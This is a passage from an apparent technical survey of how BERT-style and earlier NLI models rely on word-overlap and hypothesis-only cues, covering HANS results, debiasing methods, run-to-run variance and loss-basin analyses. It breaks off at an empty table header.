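McCoy and colleagues report no repeat runs of these experiments. BERT's accuracy on single HANS patterns can vary widely between runs, so the averages are more reliable than the result for any single pattern.

McCoy and colleagues also tested their retrained BERT on the comparison sentences from Dasgupta and colleagues ("X is more cheerful than Y"), a construction that HANS doesn't contain. BERT's accuracy on the short non-entailments rose from 28% to 73%, and on the long ones from 26% to 33%. It still got all the entailments right, so it hadn't simply started answering "non-entailment" more often. McCoy and colleagues suspect that the long sentences improved less because most HANS sentences are short. They ran this test only on BERT, so we don't know whether ESIM would have improved too.

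### Missing knowledge or unused knowledge?

McCoy and colleagues suspected that BERT had learned the grammar in pre-training but that MNLI didn't require the model to use it. BERT's perfect score after retraining doesn't settle this, because ESIM also reached nearly 100% without any pre-trained knowledge of grammar. So 30,000 pairs are enough to teach a model these patterns from scratch.

A smaller or less closely matched set of counterexamples would be more revealing. Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020) tried this by adding synthetic counterexamples to the training data. Their result is the title of their paper, *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*.

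Yaghoobzadeh, Mehri and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples*, tested a BERT-base that they had fine-tuned on MNLI in the ordinary way, without adding any data. They varied the probability threshold above which its answer on HANS counts as "entailment", which is usually about one half. They found that BERT could separate the entailments in HANS from the non-entailments, but only with a very high threshold, because it gave both kinds of pair a high probability of entailment and the true entailments a somewhat higher one.

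So after ordinary fine-tuning, BERT already had more information about these sentences than its accuracy suggests. This at least partly supports McCoy and colleagues' suspicion. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues didn't vary the threshold for an earlier model, although the test would be easy to run on ESIM.

### How a product of experts works

Adding counterexamples requires knowing how to write them. Debiasing methods instead change how a model learns from the data it already has. A common one is the product of experts, which trains two models together:

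1. A small bias-only model sees only the features that carry the cue, such as the share of the hypothesis's words that occur in the premise. It learns to predict the label from these alone.
2. For each training example, the method multiplies the bias-only model's probabilities by those of the main model, for instance BERT, and rescales the results so that they add up to one.
3. Training adjusts the main model to make this combined prediction correct.
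4. At test time, the bias-only model is dropped and the main model answers alone.

In logarithms, multiplying becomes adding:

log p(y) = log p_main(y) + log p_bias(y) − log Z

Here y is a label and Z is the number that makes the three probabilities add up to one. The loss is −log p(correct label), as in ordinary training, but p is the combined probability.

Suppose that for a pair with full word overlap, the bias-only model gives entailment a probability of 0.90 and the other two labels 0.05 each. The main model is still undecided and gives each label one third, so the combined prediction equals the bias-only one. How strongly training raises the main model's score for the correct label is proportional to 1 − p(correct label):

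| Invented pair with full overlap | Ordinary training | Product of experts |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 0.67 | 0.10 |
| Neutral | 0.67 | 0.95 |

In ordinary training, the two pairs count equally. With the product of experts, the counterexample counts more than nine times as much, because the bias-only model already predicts the fitting pair's label, which leaves the main model little to learn from that pair.

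He et al. use a closely related method called DRiFt. They train a biased model on features they know to be unreliable, then train a second model to fit the residual, which is whatever the first one can't predict. They applied it to Decomposable Attention, ESIM and BERT on SNLI and MNLI, whereas most later debiasing papers test only pre-trained models.

Debiasing can't help these three models equally, even in principle. Decomposable Attention would still ignore word order, so on much of HANS it could only reduce errors on one label by making more on the other. ESIM doesn't have this limit, since it scored almost perfectly after training on HANS-like pairs. But debiasing gives it only MNLI's few counterexamples to learn from, and the experiments with missing patterns suggest that learning one kind of counterexample helps ESIM less with other kinds than it helps BERT.

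### What debiasing does for BERT

Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues developed the second round of training that Rajaee and colleagues later examined. It uses what Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues call forgettable examples, which a model never learns or learns and then forgets. They compared their method with others for BERT-base, taking the other methods' results from the papers that introduced them.

| Training of BERT-base | MNLI | HANS |
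|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 84.4 | 62.9 |
| Second round on 63,390 random pairs | 84.3 | 63.6 |
| Second round on BERT's own forgettable pairs | 83.0 | 68.9 |
| Second round on pairs forgettable for a recurrent model | 82.9 | 70.4 |
| Second round on pairs forgettable for a bag-of-words model | 83.1 | 70.5 |
| Product of experts | 84.0 | 66.5 |
| DRiFt (He and colleagues) | 84.3 | 67.1 |
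| Reweighting (Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer) | 83.5 | 69.2 |

The second row shows that extra training alone does not explain the gain. The forgettable pairs help because they contain more counterexamples. Across MNLI, word overlap (shared words divided by all distinct words in the pair) averages 0.33 for entailed pairs and 0.22 for the others. Among the pairs that are forgettable for the bag-of-words model, entailed pairs have the lower average, at 0.26 against 0.30.

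The weaker models' forgettable pairs were more useful than BERT's own. BERT has only 17,748 forgettable pairs, but the size of the set doesn't fully explain the difference, because an equally small sample of the bag-of-words model's forgettable pairs still worked significantly better. The bag-of-words model can do little more than match words, so the pairs it gets wrong are those for which matching words is not enough.

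Counterexamples can't replace ordinary data, however. When Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues trained BERT only on the bag-of-words model's forgettable pairs, it scored 68.2% on MNLI and 55.4% on HANS. When they trained it only on BERT's own forgettable pairs, it scored 49.6% and 37.9%. A model apparently has to learn the task before it can benefit from the difficult cases.

All these methods leave BERT-base far below the 100% it reached after training on HANS-like pairs. They can only reweight examples already in MNLI, which has hardly any examples of some HANS patterns.

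Part of the improvement may come from a change in where BERT switches from "entailment" to "non-entailment", rather than from new learning. The best threshold for BERT on HANS was much higher than one half before the second round of training, and one half afterwards. BERT could already tell many of the pairs apart, and debiasing moved the switch to a more suitable place. This makes BERT more accurate on HANS, but it is a smaller achievement than learning to recognise constructions it couldn't recognise before.

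The same caution applies to paraphrase detection. On PAWS, the second round raised accuracy from 34.5% to 48.8% for BERT-base and from 48.4% to 65.2% for the large version of XLNet, another pre-trained transformer. Both gains are large, but both models still score below the 71.8% that a model would get by always answering "not a paraphrase".

The improvement is also specific to the cue. Training on the bag-of-words model's forgettable pairs did not help BERT on several other challenge sets, including the MNLI pairs that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong. BERT's accuracy on those MNLI pairs rose, from 76.5% to 78.0%, only when Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues selected the training examples with a model that saw only the hypothesis.

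### BERT and RoBERTa in 2026

*UNMASK*, published in August 2026, automates both the search for cues and the debiasing. A large language model reads training pairs without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a line of code that is true or false for any pair. Statistical tests keep the patterns that predict a label in two separate parts of the data. A language model then rewrites examples to remove a pattern while keeping the label. If the classifier's probability for the label that the pattern predicts falls significantly, *UNMASK* concludes that the classifier relies on that pattern.

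For MNLI, this process reduced 625 candidates to ten patterns. BERT-base relied on nine of them and RoBERTa-base on six. The three patterns that measure word overlap had the largest effects in both models. Removing them lowered the probability of entailment by 11 to 15 points on average.

These estimates may be somewhat too high. When a human reviewer checked 50 of the rewritten NLI pairs, the original label was still clearly correct for 45. If a rewrite turns an entailment into a neutral pair, a good model should lower its probability of entailment, but the test would count this as reliance on the cue. Only BERT relied on three of the patterns, all combinations of words associated with contradiction. This is a real difference between the two models, but the tests used only 47 to 78 rewritten pairs per pattern, too few to rule out a weaker effect in RoBERTa.

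The debiasing results are averages of three runs.

| HANS accuracy | Ordinary fine-tuning | Product of experts | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 52.4 | 63.8 | 11.4 |
| RoBERTa-base | 74.5 | 78.0 | 3.5 |

Debiasing helped the weaker of the two models more, and a variant with additional weights for each pattern gave similar gains of 12.6 and 4.1 points. BERT's scores varied by about four points between runs, so its exact gain is uncertain, but the order of the models is not. Debiased BERT was still more than ten points below RoBERTa with ordinary fine-tuning, so additional pre-training helped more than debiasing on this test.

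Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues' second round of training added 7.6 points for BERT-base and 7.0 for the large XLNet, which had started 13 points higher and ended at 83.1%. The gain depends on what a model can learn from the counterexamples as well as on how many errors it has left to correct. The results from these two models therefore don't show that a less robust model always gains more, or that ESIM, which starts even lower, would gain more than BERT.

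### Mixing examples inside the network

A method from 2025 takes a different approach to the same problem. Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*, first use a very small BERT to divide the training data. Examples that the small model gets right count as majority examples, which probably fit a heuristic, and those it gets wrong count as minority examples. During training, the method mixes the vector for each majority example with that of a random minority example with the same label:

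z = (1 − λ) · f(majority example) + λ · f(minority example)

Here f is the vector that the main model computes for a sentence pair, and λ is a random number between 0 and 0.5, so the majority example always supplies at least half of the mixture. For example, the method might mix part of the vector of an entailed pair with low word overlap into the vector of an entailed pair with high overlap. The label stays the same but the cue becomes weaker, so the model has to rely on features that the two pairs share.

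Over five runs, the method raised BERT-base's average accuracy on HANS from 62.4% to 75.6% and lowered it on MNLI by 0.3 points. In the same comparison, the product of experts reached 69.7% on HANS and lowered MNLI accuracy by 1.1 points.

Larger pre-trained models gained less. BERT-large rose from 73.8% to 78.2% and RoBERTa-large from 74.7% to 80.1%. The debiased RoBERTa-large is no more robust than the one Bhargava and colleagues fine-tuned normally in 2021, so a gain is meaningful only against a baseline from the same experiment.

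Korakakis and colleagues also measured how easily a simple classifier can recover the cues from a model's internal vectors. A higher score means the cues are easier to recover.

| BERT-base trained on MNLI | Word overlap | Subsequence |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 2.9 | 2.5 |
| Product of experts | 3.9 | 4.1 |
| Interpolation | 2.7 | 2.5 |

Product-of-experts training made BERT more accurate on HANS, but it also made word overlap easier to find in the model's vectors. These results are compatible because a model has to detect high overlap in order to discount it. With interpolation, the scores for finding overlap hardly differ from those after ordinary fine-tuning, given that they vary by about 0.3 between runs, so there is little evidence that this method removes the cue either.

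Studies disagree about whether debiasing has to change the whole network. One method retrains only the last layer of the fine-tuned network, on a sample in which the cue no longer predicts the label. Korakakis and colleagues report that this raised BERT-base from 62.4% to 72.3% on HANS. *UNMASK* found no gain in robustness for BERT and a loss of 3.4 points on MNLI. The two papers balanced their samples differently, which may explain the disagreement. The first result fits the idea that BERT already has the information it needs and only lacks a better decision rule, but the second counts against it.

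### Counterexamples written by people

Counterexamples from templates are easy to produce but repetitive, so another research group asked crowd workers to write natural ones. Each worker received a pair from SNLI and edited either the premise or the hypothesis just enough to make a different label correct. The result is called counterfactually augmented data. Because the original and edited versions are nearly identical, a model trained on both should learn what the label depends on from the few words that differ.

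Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, tested whether adding edited examples to the training data improves generalization. They trained RoBERTa-base on three sets: 1,700 original SNLI pairs, those pairs plus their edited versions (8,300 in total), and 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs. They trained 20 times on each set, with varying settings, and tested the models on MNLI.

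Adding the edited pairs to the 1,700 originals improved accuracy on MNLI, but training on 8,300 ordinary pairs improved it at least as much. Since workers probably need about as long to edit a pair as to write a new one, Huang and colleagues see no obvious benefit in collecting edited pairs for training. On a test that appends a true but irrelevant phrase containing a negation to every hypothesis, the models trained on edited pairs did worse than models trained on ordinary pairs or even on the 1,700 originals alone. The edits may have strengthened the link between negation and contradiction that they were supposed to weaken.

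None of this made RoBERTa robust to word overlap. Huang and colleagues also tested on HANS, the adversarial examples from McCoy and colleagues, but accuracy was so consistently below 3% that they didn't report the details. The small training set is probably one reason. It had 8,300 pairs, about 2% as many as MNLI has, and RoBERTa-base does far better on HANS when it trains on all of MNLI.

Another likely reason is lack of variety. The edited set has only about 70% as many different four-word sequences as the ordinary set of the same size, since each edit repeats most of an existing sentence. The workers could also change whatever they liked, and their instructions didn't direct them to cases where reordering the same words changes the meaning, which make up nearly all HANS-like pairs. In *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, Joshi and He (2021) likewise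 found that the benefit depends on the kinds of edit in the data, and Huang and colleagues suggest that experts should guide the workers towards particular heuristics.

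## How far can the HANS results be trusted?

Most of the evidence that BERT-style models rely less on word overlap comes from HANS. The first HANS comparison reported no repeat runs, so chance or software differences could account for part of the gap between models. HANS may also measure something besides reliance on word overlap, such as familiarity with unusual sentence structures.

### One hundred runs of the same model

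McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base on MNLI 100 times, for three epochs from the same pre-trained weights. The runs differed only in the starting weights of the small output layer and the order of the training examples. They gave very similar results on ordinary MNLI pairs. Accuracy stayed between 83.6% and 84.8%, and two runs gave the same label to 93.1% of the pairs on average. All 100 runs got the same 6,526 of the 9,815 pairs right and the same 526 wrong.

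The runs also scored similarly on the entailed half of HANS, where none fell below 93% on any of the three heuristics, but they varied more on the non-entailed half. The table compares their scores with the single scores from 2019, in percent. The standard deviation (SD) measures how far a typical run lies from the average.

| Not entailed | ESIM, 2019 | SPINN, 2019 | BERT, 2019 | Lowest of 100 BERTs | Average | Highest | SD |
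|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 1 | 2 | 16 | 5 | 28 | 55 | 12 |
| Subsequence | 2 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 14 | 2 |
| Constituent | 1 | 11 | 16 | 3 | 13 | 24 | 4 |

Most of the variation among the 100 runs is in lexical overlap, where the BERT in the original comparison scored one standard deviation below the average. Over all six parts of HANS, the runs average about 56.7%, two points higher than the original.

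Even the worst of the 100 BERT runs beat every earlier model on lexical overlap, so BERT's lead there was not luck. On subsequences, BERT has no lead over SPINN, whose 6% is above BERT's average. On constituents, SPINN's 11% is well inside BERT's range, so another BERT run could easily have reversed their order.

Single patterns vary even more. The second column gives the best score of any earlier model in 2019.

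| Pattern (not entailed) | Best earlier model | Lowest BERT | Average BERT | Highest BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 3 | 0 | 19 | 66 |
| Phrase after a noun, words rearranged | 1 | 4 | 41 | 76 |
| Relative clause, words rearranged | 6 | 9 | 33 | 67 |
| Conjunction ("the drivers and the pilots") | 1 | 12 | 45 | 72 |
| Passive | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| "The nurse heard the driver resigned" | 9 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
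| Clause after "unless" or "if" | 29 | 14 | 41 | 70 |
| Clause after "said that" | 1 | 2 | 17 | 42 |
| Clauses joined by "or" | 20 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The original BERT's 0% on swapped subjects and objects is the bottom of a wide range across runs. BERT consistently fails on passives, with no run getting more than 4% right. Its advantage over earlier models on rearranged phrases, relative clauses and conjunctions also holds in every run. But SPINN, an earlier model, scored 20% on clauses joined by "or", far above the best of the 100 BERTs with this training.

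The earlier models have no comparable set of runs, so their results are now the weaker part of the comparison. McCoy and colleagues cite an experiment in which 50 copies of one sequence-to-sequence network, trained on an artificial task, scored anywhere from near 0% to over 90% on new kinds of input. A single ESIM score might therefore not be typical. He, Zha and Wang trained ESIM independently, and their model also got almost none of the non-entailment cases right, so it is unlikely that ESIM regularly matches BERT's average of 28% on lexical overlap. But two results are too few to show how high ESIM's best runs would score.

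Repeating a run narrows the uncertainty about a model's average according to a simple rule:

standard error = SD / √(number of runs)

The standard error of BERT's mean score on the non-entailed lexical overlap pairs is 12 points with one run, 5.4 with five and 1.2 with 100. If two laboratories each train BERT once, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of about 17 points (√2 × 12).

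### The same model in different programs

Repeating runs with one training program doesn't show how much the score depends on the program. Bhargava and colleagues note that published HANS scores for ordinary BERT-base ranged from 50.0% to 62.5%. With their own program, the model averaged 69% over 16 runs (standard deviation 4 points). With the Hugging Face program, it averaged 54.0% over three runs (standard deviation 0.8 points). The small spread across those three runs alone would have made the score look very precise, even though the average with the other program was 15 points higher.

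The usual training settings don't explain all of this. The BERT-base that Rajaee and colleagues trained scored 63.9% after three epochs, about seven points above the average of the 100 runs. According to Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, the 100 runs used the default learning rate and batch size. Rajaee and colleagues used the same values. Bhargava and colleagues mention earlier work in which even the version of a linear algebra library affected results.

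A difference between two models is more convincing if it appears in both of Bhargava and colleagues' programs and exceeds the variation between runs.

| Difference in HANS accuracy (points) | Hugging Face program | Own program |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base over BERT-base | 19.1 | 8.7 |
| BERT-large over BERT-base | 18.1 | 8.8 |
| RoBERTa-base over BERT-large | 1.1 | −0.1 |
| ALBERT-base over BERT-base | 12.6 | 0.2 |

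RoBERTa-base and BERT-large are reliably ahead of BERT-base, though a very good run of BERT-base in the second program could match an average run of either. There is no reliable difference between RoBERTa-base and BERT-large. ALBERT-base's lead over BERT-base, which looked like evidence that depth matters more than the number of weights, disappears in the second program. (ALBERT-base's lead over BERT-mini, which has about as many parameters, holds in both programs.)

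ESIM scored 49% to 50% in the two published evaluations, so BERT-base's lead over it ranges from nothing to almost 20 points, depending on whose BERT-base result is used. In the experiments covered so far, every published score for BERT-large and RoBERTa on the full HANS set, after ordinary fine-tuning on all of MNLI, is more than 20 points above ESIM's. Even if a better program raised ESIM's score by 15 points, as happened with BERT-base, ESIM would still be behind both models.

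### Why runs on the same data diverge

McCoy and colleagues suspected that training could end in many different places that are equally good for MNLI. Juneja and colleagues tested this on the same 100 models. A model is a long list of weights, so one can mix two models, A and B, in any proportion:

mixture = α × A + (1 − α) × B

As α goes from 0 to 1, the mixture moves in a straight line from B to A. Juneja and colleagues measured the loss on held-out MNLI pairs along this line. If the loss stays low, the two models lie in the same low-loss region, or basin. If it rises in between, a barrier separates them. The height of the barrier is

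max over α of [ L(αA + (1 − α)B) − αL(A) − (1 − α)L(B) ]

where L is the loss. To measure the distance between two models, they took the highest barrier on any stretch of the line, then grouped the models by distance.

The models fell into two groups, one of 88 and one of 12. The larger group averaged 30.1% on the non-entailed lexical overlap pairs and the smaller group 9.6%, although their MNLI averages were similar, at 84.4% and 83.9%. The distances used to group the models all came from ordinary MNLI pairs, so the grouping predicted a difference on HANS without using any HANS examples.

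Both groups seem to use heuristics. The larger group gets 70% of the lexical overlap pairs wrong. The models that do well on the non-entailed constituent pairs tend to be in the smaller group, and Juneja and colleagues attribute this to those models ignoring sentence structure altogether. On this reading, the smaller group treats sentences as unordered sets of words, while the larger group detects phrases but wrongly treats a complete phrase as necessarily true.

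Group membership also explains only part of the variation in lexical overlap scores, roughly 30% of the variance based on the published averages and standard deviations. Within the larger group, scores have a standard deviation of 11 points, almost as large as across all 100 runs. The barriers between the two basins exist only along straight lines, since Juneja and colleagues easily found curved paths of nearly constant loss between them.

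More training may not move a model out of the smaller basin. In a parallel experiment on paraphrases, models near the boundary drifted towards the larger group, but those in the middle of the smaller group became more settled there. RoBERTa showed no clear groups and did better on lexical overlap, so the two basins could be specific to BERT's shorter pre-training.

Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, checked the result in another way. They took the ten best and ten worst of the 100 models on lexical overlap, joined the early layers of one model to the later layers of another, and tested the combination on MNLI. Joining two models from the same set of ten barely reduced accuracy, whichever layer they were joined at. Joining one of the best models to one of the worst also made little difference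 in the early layers, but accuracy dropped significantly when they were joined after about three quarters of the layers. The models apparently process sentences in much the same way until the last few layers.

This supports the idea that the runs differ in kind and not just in degree. But it uses the same 100 models and leaves out the 80 in the middle, where gradual differences would show. Brown and colleagues call the split by HANS score and the split by basin essentially equivalent, which is hard to reconcile with the wide spread inside the larger basin.

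A single trained model contains similar variety. In *The Heuristic Core*, Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024) switched off half of the components of one fine-tuned BERT. In practice, these were always attention heads, which determine which other words a word's vector draws on. They repeated this with 12 random seeds, each time changing the model's answers on MNLI as little as possible. The reduced models all stayed within three points of the full model's MNLI accuracy, but on clauses under "if" they scored anywhere from 4.1% to 50.2%. When they removed 70% of the components, the results on the two tests were close to ESIM's, with accuracy still about 75% on MNLI but collapsing on almost all the non-entailed HANS patterns they examined.

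Nine attention heads remained in every reduced model, and four of them link words that occur in both sentences. Removing these heads from the full model sharply lowered accuracy on the non-entailed pairs instead of correcting the heuristic. Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that BERT first learns to detect shared words and later adds heads that use this information more carefully. MNLI accuracy hardly depends on these later heads, which would explain why runs with the same MNLI score can differ so much on HANS.

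### Is it the heuristic or the grammar?

The second doubt would remain even with thousands of runs. HANS has to change something other than word overlap to get from an entailment to a non-entailment, and a model may fail because of that other change. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, base this criticism on two probabilities:

- Necessity: among examples that have the feature and the label, the probability that the label would change if the feature did.
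- Sufficiency: among examples that have neither, the probability that adding the feature would produce the label.

Joshi and colleagues class word overlap as high in necessity and low in sufficiency for entailment. "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the doctor", but not "The actor paid the guard". Changing a shared word usually destroys the entailment, so even a perfect model has to take account of which words match. A model goes wrong if it treats matching words as enough for entailment. HANS tests for this mistake by keeping the overlap at 100% and varying the grammar. Its sentences include passives and adverbs such as "probably", which Joshi and colleagues say are rare in MNLI.

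They compared HANS with pairs from MNLI's own held-out data in which more than 80% of the hypothesis's words occur in the premise.

| Accuracy | HANS, entailed | HANS, not entailed | MNLI high overlap, entailed | MNLI high overlap, not entailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 99.2 | 12.9 | 96.4 | 82.5 |
| RoBERTa-large | 99.9 | 56.2 | 97.1 | 93.6 |

Both models get most of the non-entailments right on the natural pairs. Joshi and colleagues infer that the drop on HANS could come partly from grammar the models didn't learn to handle, and that we can't tell from HANS scores alone how heavily a model relies on overlap.

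The first weakness of this inference is that natural non-entailments may contain other cues. "The museum is open on Sundays" and "The museum is not open on Sundays" overlap by 86%, and a model can classify the pair correctly from the word "not" alone. About half of the full-overlap counterexamples that McCoy and colleagues counted in MNLI contain a similar cue, a negation in the premise only. Joshi and colleagues report no separate score for pairs without such cues, so some of the 93.6% may come from a different heuristic.

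The other weakness is that their MNLI pairs mostly have high overlap while HANS pairs have full overlap, and this difference matters a great deal. On natural SNLI non-entailments, which were not generated from templates, Rajaee and colleagues found scores of 83.0% with high but incomplete overlap and 13.3% with full overlap. These are almost identical to BERT-base's 82.5% and 12.9% in the table above.

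Models can therefore fail as badly as they do on HANS even when the grammar is familiar. Unfamiliar grammar could still contribute to the HANS failure. Rajaee and colleagues also warn that SNLI's rare groups contain noisy examples, so settling this would require rechecking the labels of the full-overlap pairs by hand.

The criticism affects how large the problem appears more than how the models rank. RoBERTa-large beats BERT-base on the non-entailment examples in both tests, by 43 points on HANS and 11 on MNLI. Joshi and colleagues tested no model earlier than BERT, so their comparison doesn't show whether ESIM would do nearly as well as BERT on the natural pairs.

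### The opposite bias at low overlap

Every pair in HANS has full word overlap, so HANS can't show whether a model also uses the reverse rule, that few shared words mean non-entailment. Rajaee and colleagues tested for this rule by running MNLI-trained models on SNLI pairs with little overlap.

| Word overlap in SNLI | BERT, entailed | BERT, not entailed | RoBERTa, entailed | RoBERTa, not entailed |
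|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% to just under 60% | 74.2 | 91.9 | 85.8 | 90.2 |
| 20% to just under 40% | 64.5 | 95.1 | 78.5 | 93.8 |
| Above 0 but under 20% | 55.5 | 96.7 | 68.6 | 96.0 |
| None | 61.6 | 95.2 | 77.2 | 93.6 |

As word overlap between the premise and hypothesis falls, BERT-base and RoBERTa-base miss more entailments, such as the one from "A couple sits in the grass" to "People are outside". Below 20% overlap, BERT-base is 41 points less accurate on entailments than on non-entailments, and the gap for RoBERTa-base is 27 points. This bias is weaker than the bias at full overlap, but it affects a much wider range of pairs.

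Longer fine-tuning, a second round of fine-tuning on forgettable examples, and the product of experts all improved accuracy on HANS's non-entailments, but none helped much on low-overlap entailments. A method that reduces the word-overlap bias only for high-overlap pairs, the only kind in HANS, can therefore look like a general fix.

But low overlap may not be the whole cause. Entailments with few shared words are often harder because recognising them takes knowledge of the world. Joshi and colleagues give the example of inferring that someone who lives in northern Canada lives in a cold place. They trained RoBERTa-large only on high-overlap pairs, with the labels balanced so that overlap did not predict the label. The model still did poorly on low-overlap pairs, especially the entailments. The scores in the table also rise slightly when overlap drops to zero, which a simple "fewer shared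 words" rule would not predict.

An experiment by Bhargava and colleagues suggests the opposite. They inserted random characters into 30% of the content words in MNLI training pairs that were hard for the models, which reduces exact matches. Accuracy on entailments rose by 18 points for BERT-base and 12 for RoBERTa-base, though it should have dropped if low overlap pushed models towards non-entailment. Accuracy on contradictions fell by 29 and 8 points. The result may not carry over to ordinary pairs, because the sentences were damaged and the models' predictions on them were already uncertain. It does suggest that the effect of overlap depends on what other information the model can use.

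### What a fair comparison would need

A fair comparison of ESIM with BERT would start with enough runs of both. To measure the difference between two models' averages to within d points, with 95% confidence, each needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 × SD / d)²

runs, assuming that both vary equally. With BERT's standard deviation of 12 on non-entailed lexical overlap pairs, that means about 44 runs each for a margin of 5 points and 11 for a margin of 10. Even this would understate BERT's variability, because all 100 runs began with the same pre-trained weights. McCoy and colleagues expect that repeating the pre-training as well would increase the spread.

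The models would also need equal tuning. In the original comparison, McCoy and colleagues ran Decomposable Attention and ESIM in one software library but trained SPINN and BERT with code released alongside the papers that introduced them. Tu and colleagues copied their ESIM score from another paper and fine-tuned their own models for up to 20 epochs. Since changing the program can shift BERT-base's score by 15 points, each model should get the same number of trial settings and the same stopping rule, chosen without looking at the challenge set.

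HANS should be only one of the tests, because the size of a model's advantage depends heavily on the test. Rajaee and colleagues found that RoBERTa-base beat BERT-base by 19 points on HANS's non-entailments but by only 4 on natural full-overlap non-entailments from SNLI. On WANLI, whose examples GPT-3 wrote and crowd workers checked, it led by 3 points overall, and by 13 on entailments with less than 20% overlap. To tell whether BERT's advantage over ESIM extends beyond the HANS templates, researchers would need to test ESIM on low-overlap entailments and on natural full-overlap pairs with rechecked labels and no negation that reveals the answer.

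## Do BERT-style models rely less on single words that give away the label?

HANS tests for word overlap, but not for cues in the hypothesis alone, such as the word "nobody". BERT-style models lose less accuracy than earlier models on some tests related to these cues. On others they lose as much or more, and stay ahead only because their accuracy was higher to begin with.

### How closely single words go with labels

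Gururangan and colleagues' measure of association, pointwise mutual information (PMI), is easier to read in an equivalent form:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(label | word) / p(label) ]

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares how common a label is among pairs that contain a word with how common it is overall. In *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023) count 2,381 SNLI training pairs with the word "nobody", and 2,368 of them are contradictions. Since a third of all pairs are contradictions, the PMI is log(0.995 / 0.333) = 1.09, using natural logarithms. The maximum with three equally common labels is log 3, or 1.10. Only about 45% of pairs with "not" are contradictions, which gives a PMI of about 0.30.

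A rare word can reach the maximum score by chance, for example if it occurs five times, always in contradictions. Gururangan and colleagues therefore add 100 to each word-label count before calculating the scores. The score for "nobody" then drops only slightly, to log(0.921 / 0.333) = 1.02, while the rare word's score drops to log(0.344 / 0.333) = 0.03.

In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) used a simpler measure, p(label | word), the probability of a label given a word. The table lists some of the SNLI words with the highest values.

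| Label | Share of hypotheses with the word that have this label |
|---|---|
| Entailment | "instrument" 90%, "humans" 88%, "touching" 83% |
| Neutral | "tall" 93%, "competition" 88%, "because" 83% |
| Contradiction | "nobody" 100%, "empty" 93%, "asleep" 91%, "cat" 84% |

The words that give away the neutral label mostly add a detail that the premise doesn't specify, such as a person's height. Gururangan and colleagues found the same pattern with "sad", "popular" and "favorite". When writing entailments, workers also replaced exact numbers with "some" or "at least".

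Pairs of words can predict the label even better than single words. Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, found that "nobody is" occurs 1,784 times in SNLI's training hypotheses, always in a contradiction. "At home" occurs 1,848 times, 93% of the time in a contradiction, although neither word is negative.

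Contradiction seems to have the strongest cues. In *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026), a hypothesis-only model had an average confidence of 0.84 on the features most typical of contradiction, such as "nobody" and "never". The averages were 0.62 for neutral and 0.58 for entailment.

### Accuracy without the premise

Hypothesis-only models combine many such clues. The scores below are percentages.

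| Classifier that sees only the hypothesis | SNLI | MNLI matched | MNLI mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the most common label | 34.3 | 35.4 | 35.2 |
| Words and word pairs (Gururangan and colleagues) | 67.0 | 53.9 | 52.3 |
| Recurrent network (Poliak and colleagues) | 69.0 | 55.5 | 55.2 |
| ELECTRA-Small (Román Jaimes) | 61.6 | not reported | not reported |

The cues are much weaker in MNLI than in SNLI, but a classifier still gains about 20 points on MNLI over always choosing the most common label. ELECTRA-Small, a small BERT-style model, reached 89.4% on SNLI when given both sentences. Without the premise, it did worse than the two classifiers from 2018. A hypothesis-only score is therefore a lower limit on how much information the hypotheses contain about the label, since another classifier, or the same one trained differently, may find more.

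Poliak and colleagues trained their hypothesis-only network on ten datasets, and on six it did better than always guessing the most common label. In relative terms, the largest gains were on SNLI and MNLI, the two datasets where people wrote hypotheses to fit a given label. On MPE, where workers judged ready-made hypotheses, the network did no better than guessing the most common label, and few words appeared under one label more than two thirds of the time.

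A high score doesn't always come from a spurious correlation. In one of the ten datasets, each hypothesis attributes a property to a participant in an event, and the network labelled 86.6% correctly, more than the best published model that also used the premise. It could correctly label "Experts were sentient" true and "The campaign was sentient" false, because experts are sentient and campaigns aren't, whatever the premise. Poliak and colleagues treat this as a different kind of bias, since it reflects real facts about the world.

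*Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) also reports such cues in NLI data written by three large language models instead of crowd workers. Hypothesis-only classifiers trained on one model's data worked much better on another model's data than on SNLI, which suggests that the models produce similar cues, somewhat different from those of human writers.

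### An available cue and a cue in use

A hypothesis-only score shows that the cues exist, but not that a model given both sentences uses them, since that model can compare the sentences instead. Of every 100 SNLI pairs, ELECTRA-Small labels about 62 correctly from the hypothesis alone and 89 from both sentences. The full model would have the same accuracy whether it guessed those 62 from giveaway words and used the premise only for the other 27, or compared the sentences in all 89 cases.

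Román Jaimes writes that any accuracy between 33.3% and 61.6% likely comes from spurious correlations, but this assumes that models use the cues available to them.

One way to find out is to take a model trained on both sentences and remove the premise only at test time. Aspillaga, Carvallo and Araujo (2020), in *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks*, did this on MNLI with the large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet and with two older recurrent models. (A BiLSTM is a recurrent network that reads a sentence in both directions.)

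| Model trained on both sentences | MNLI matched, without premise |
|---|---|
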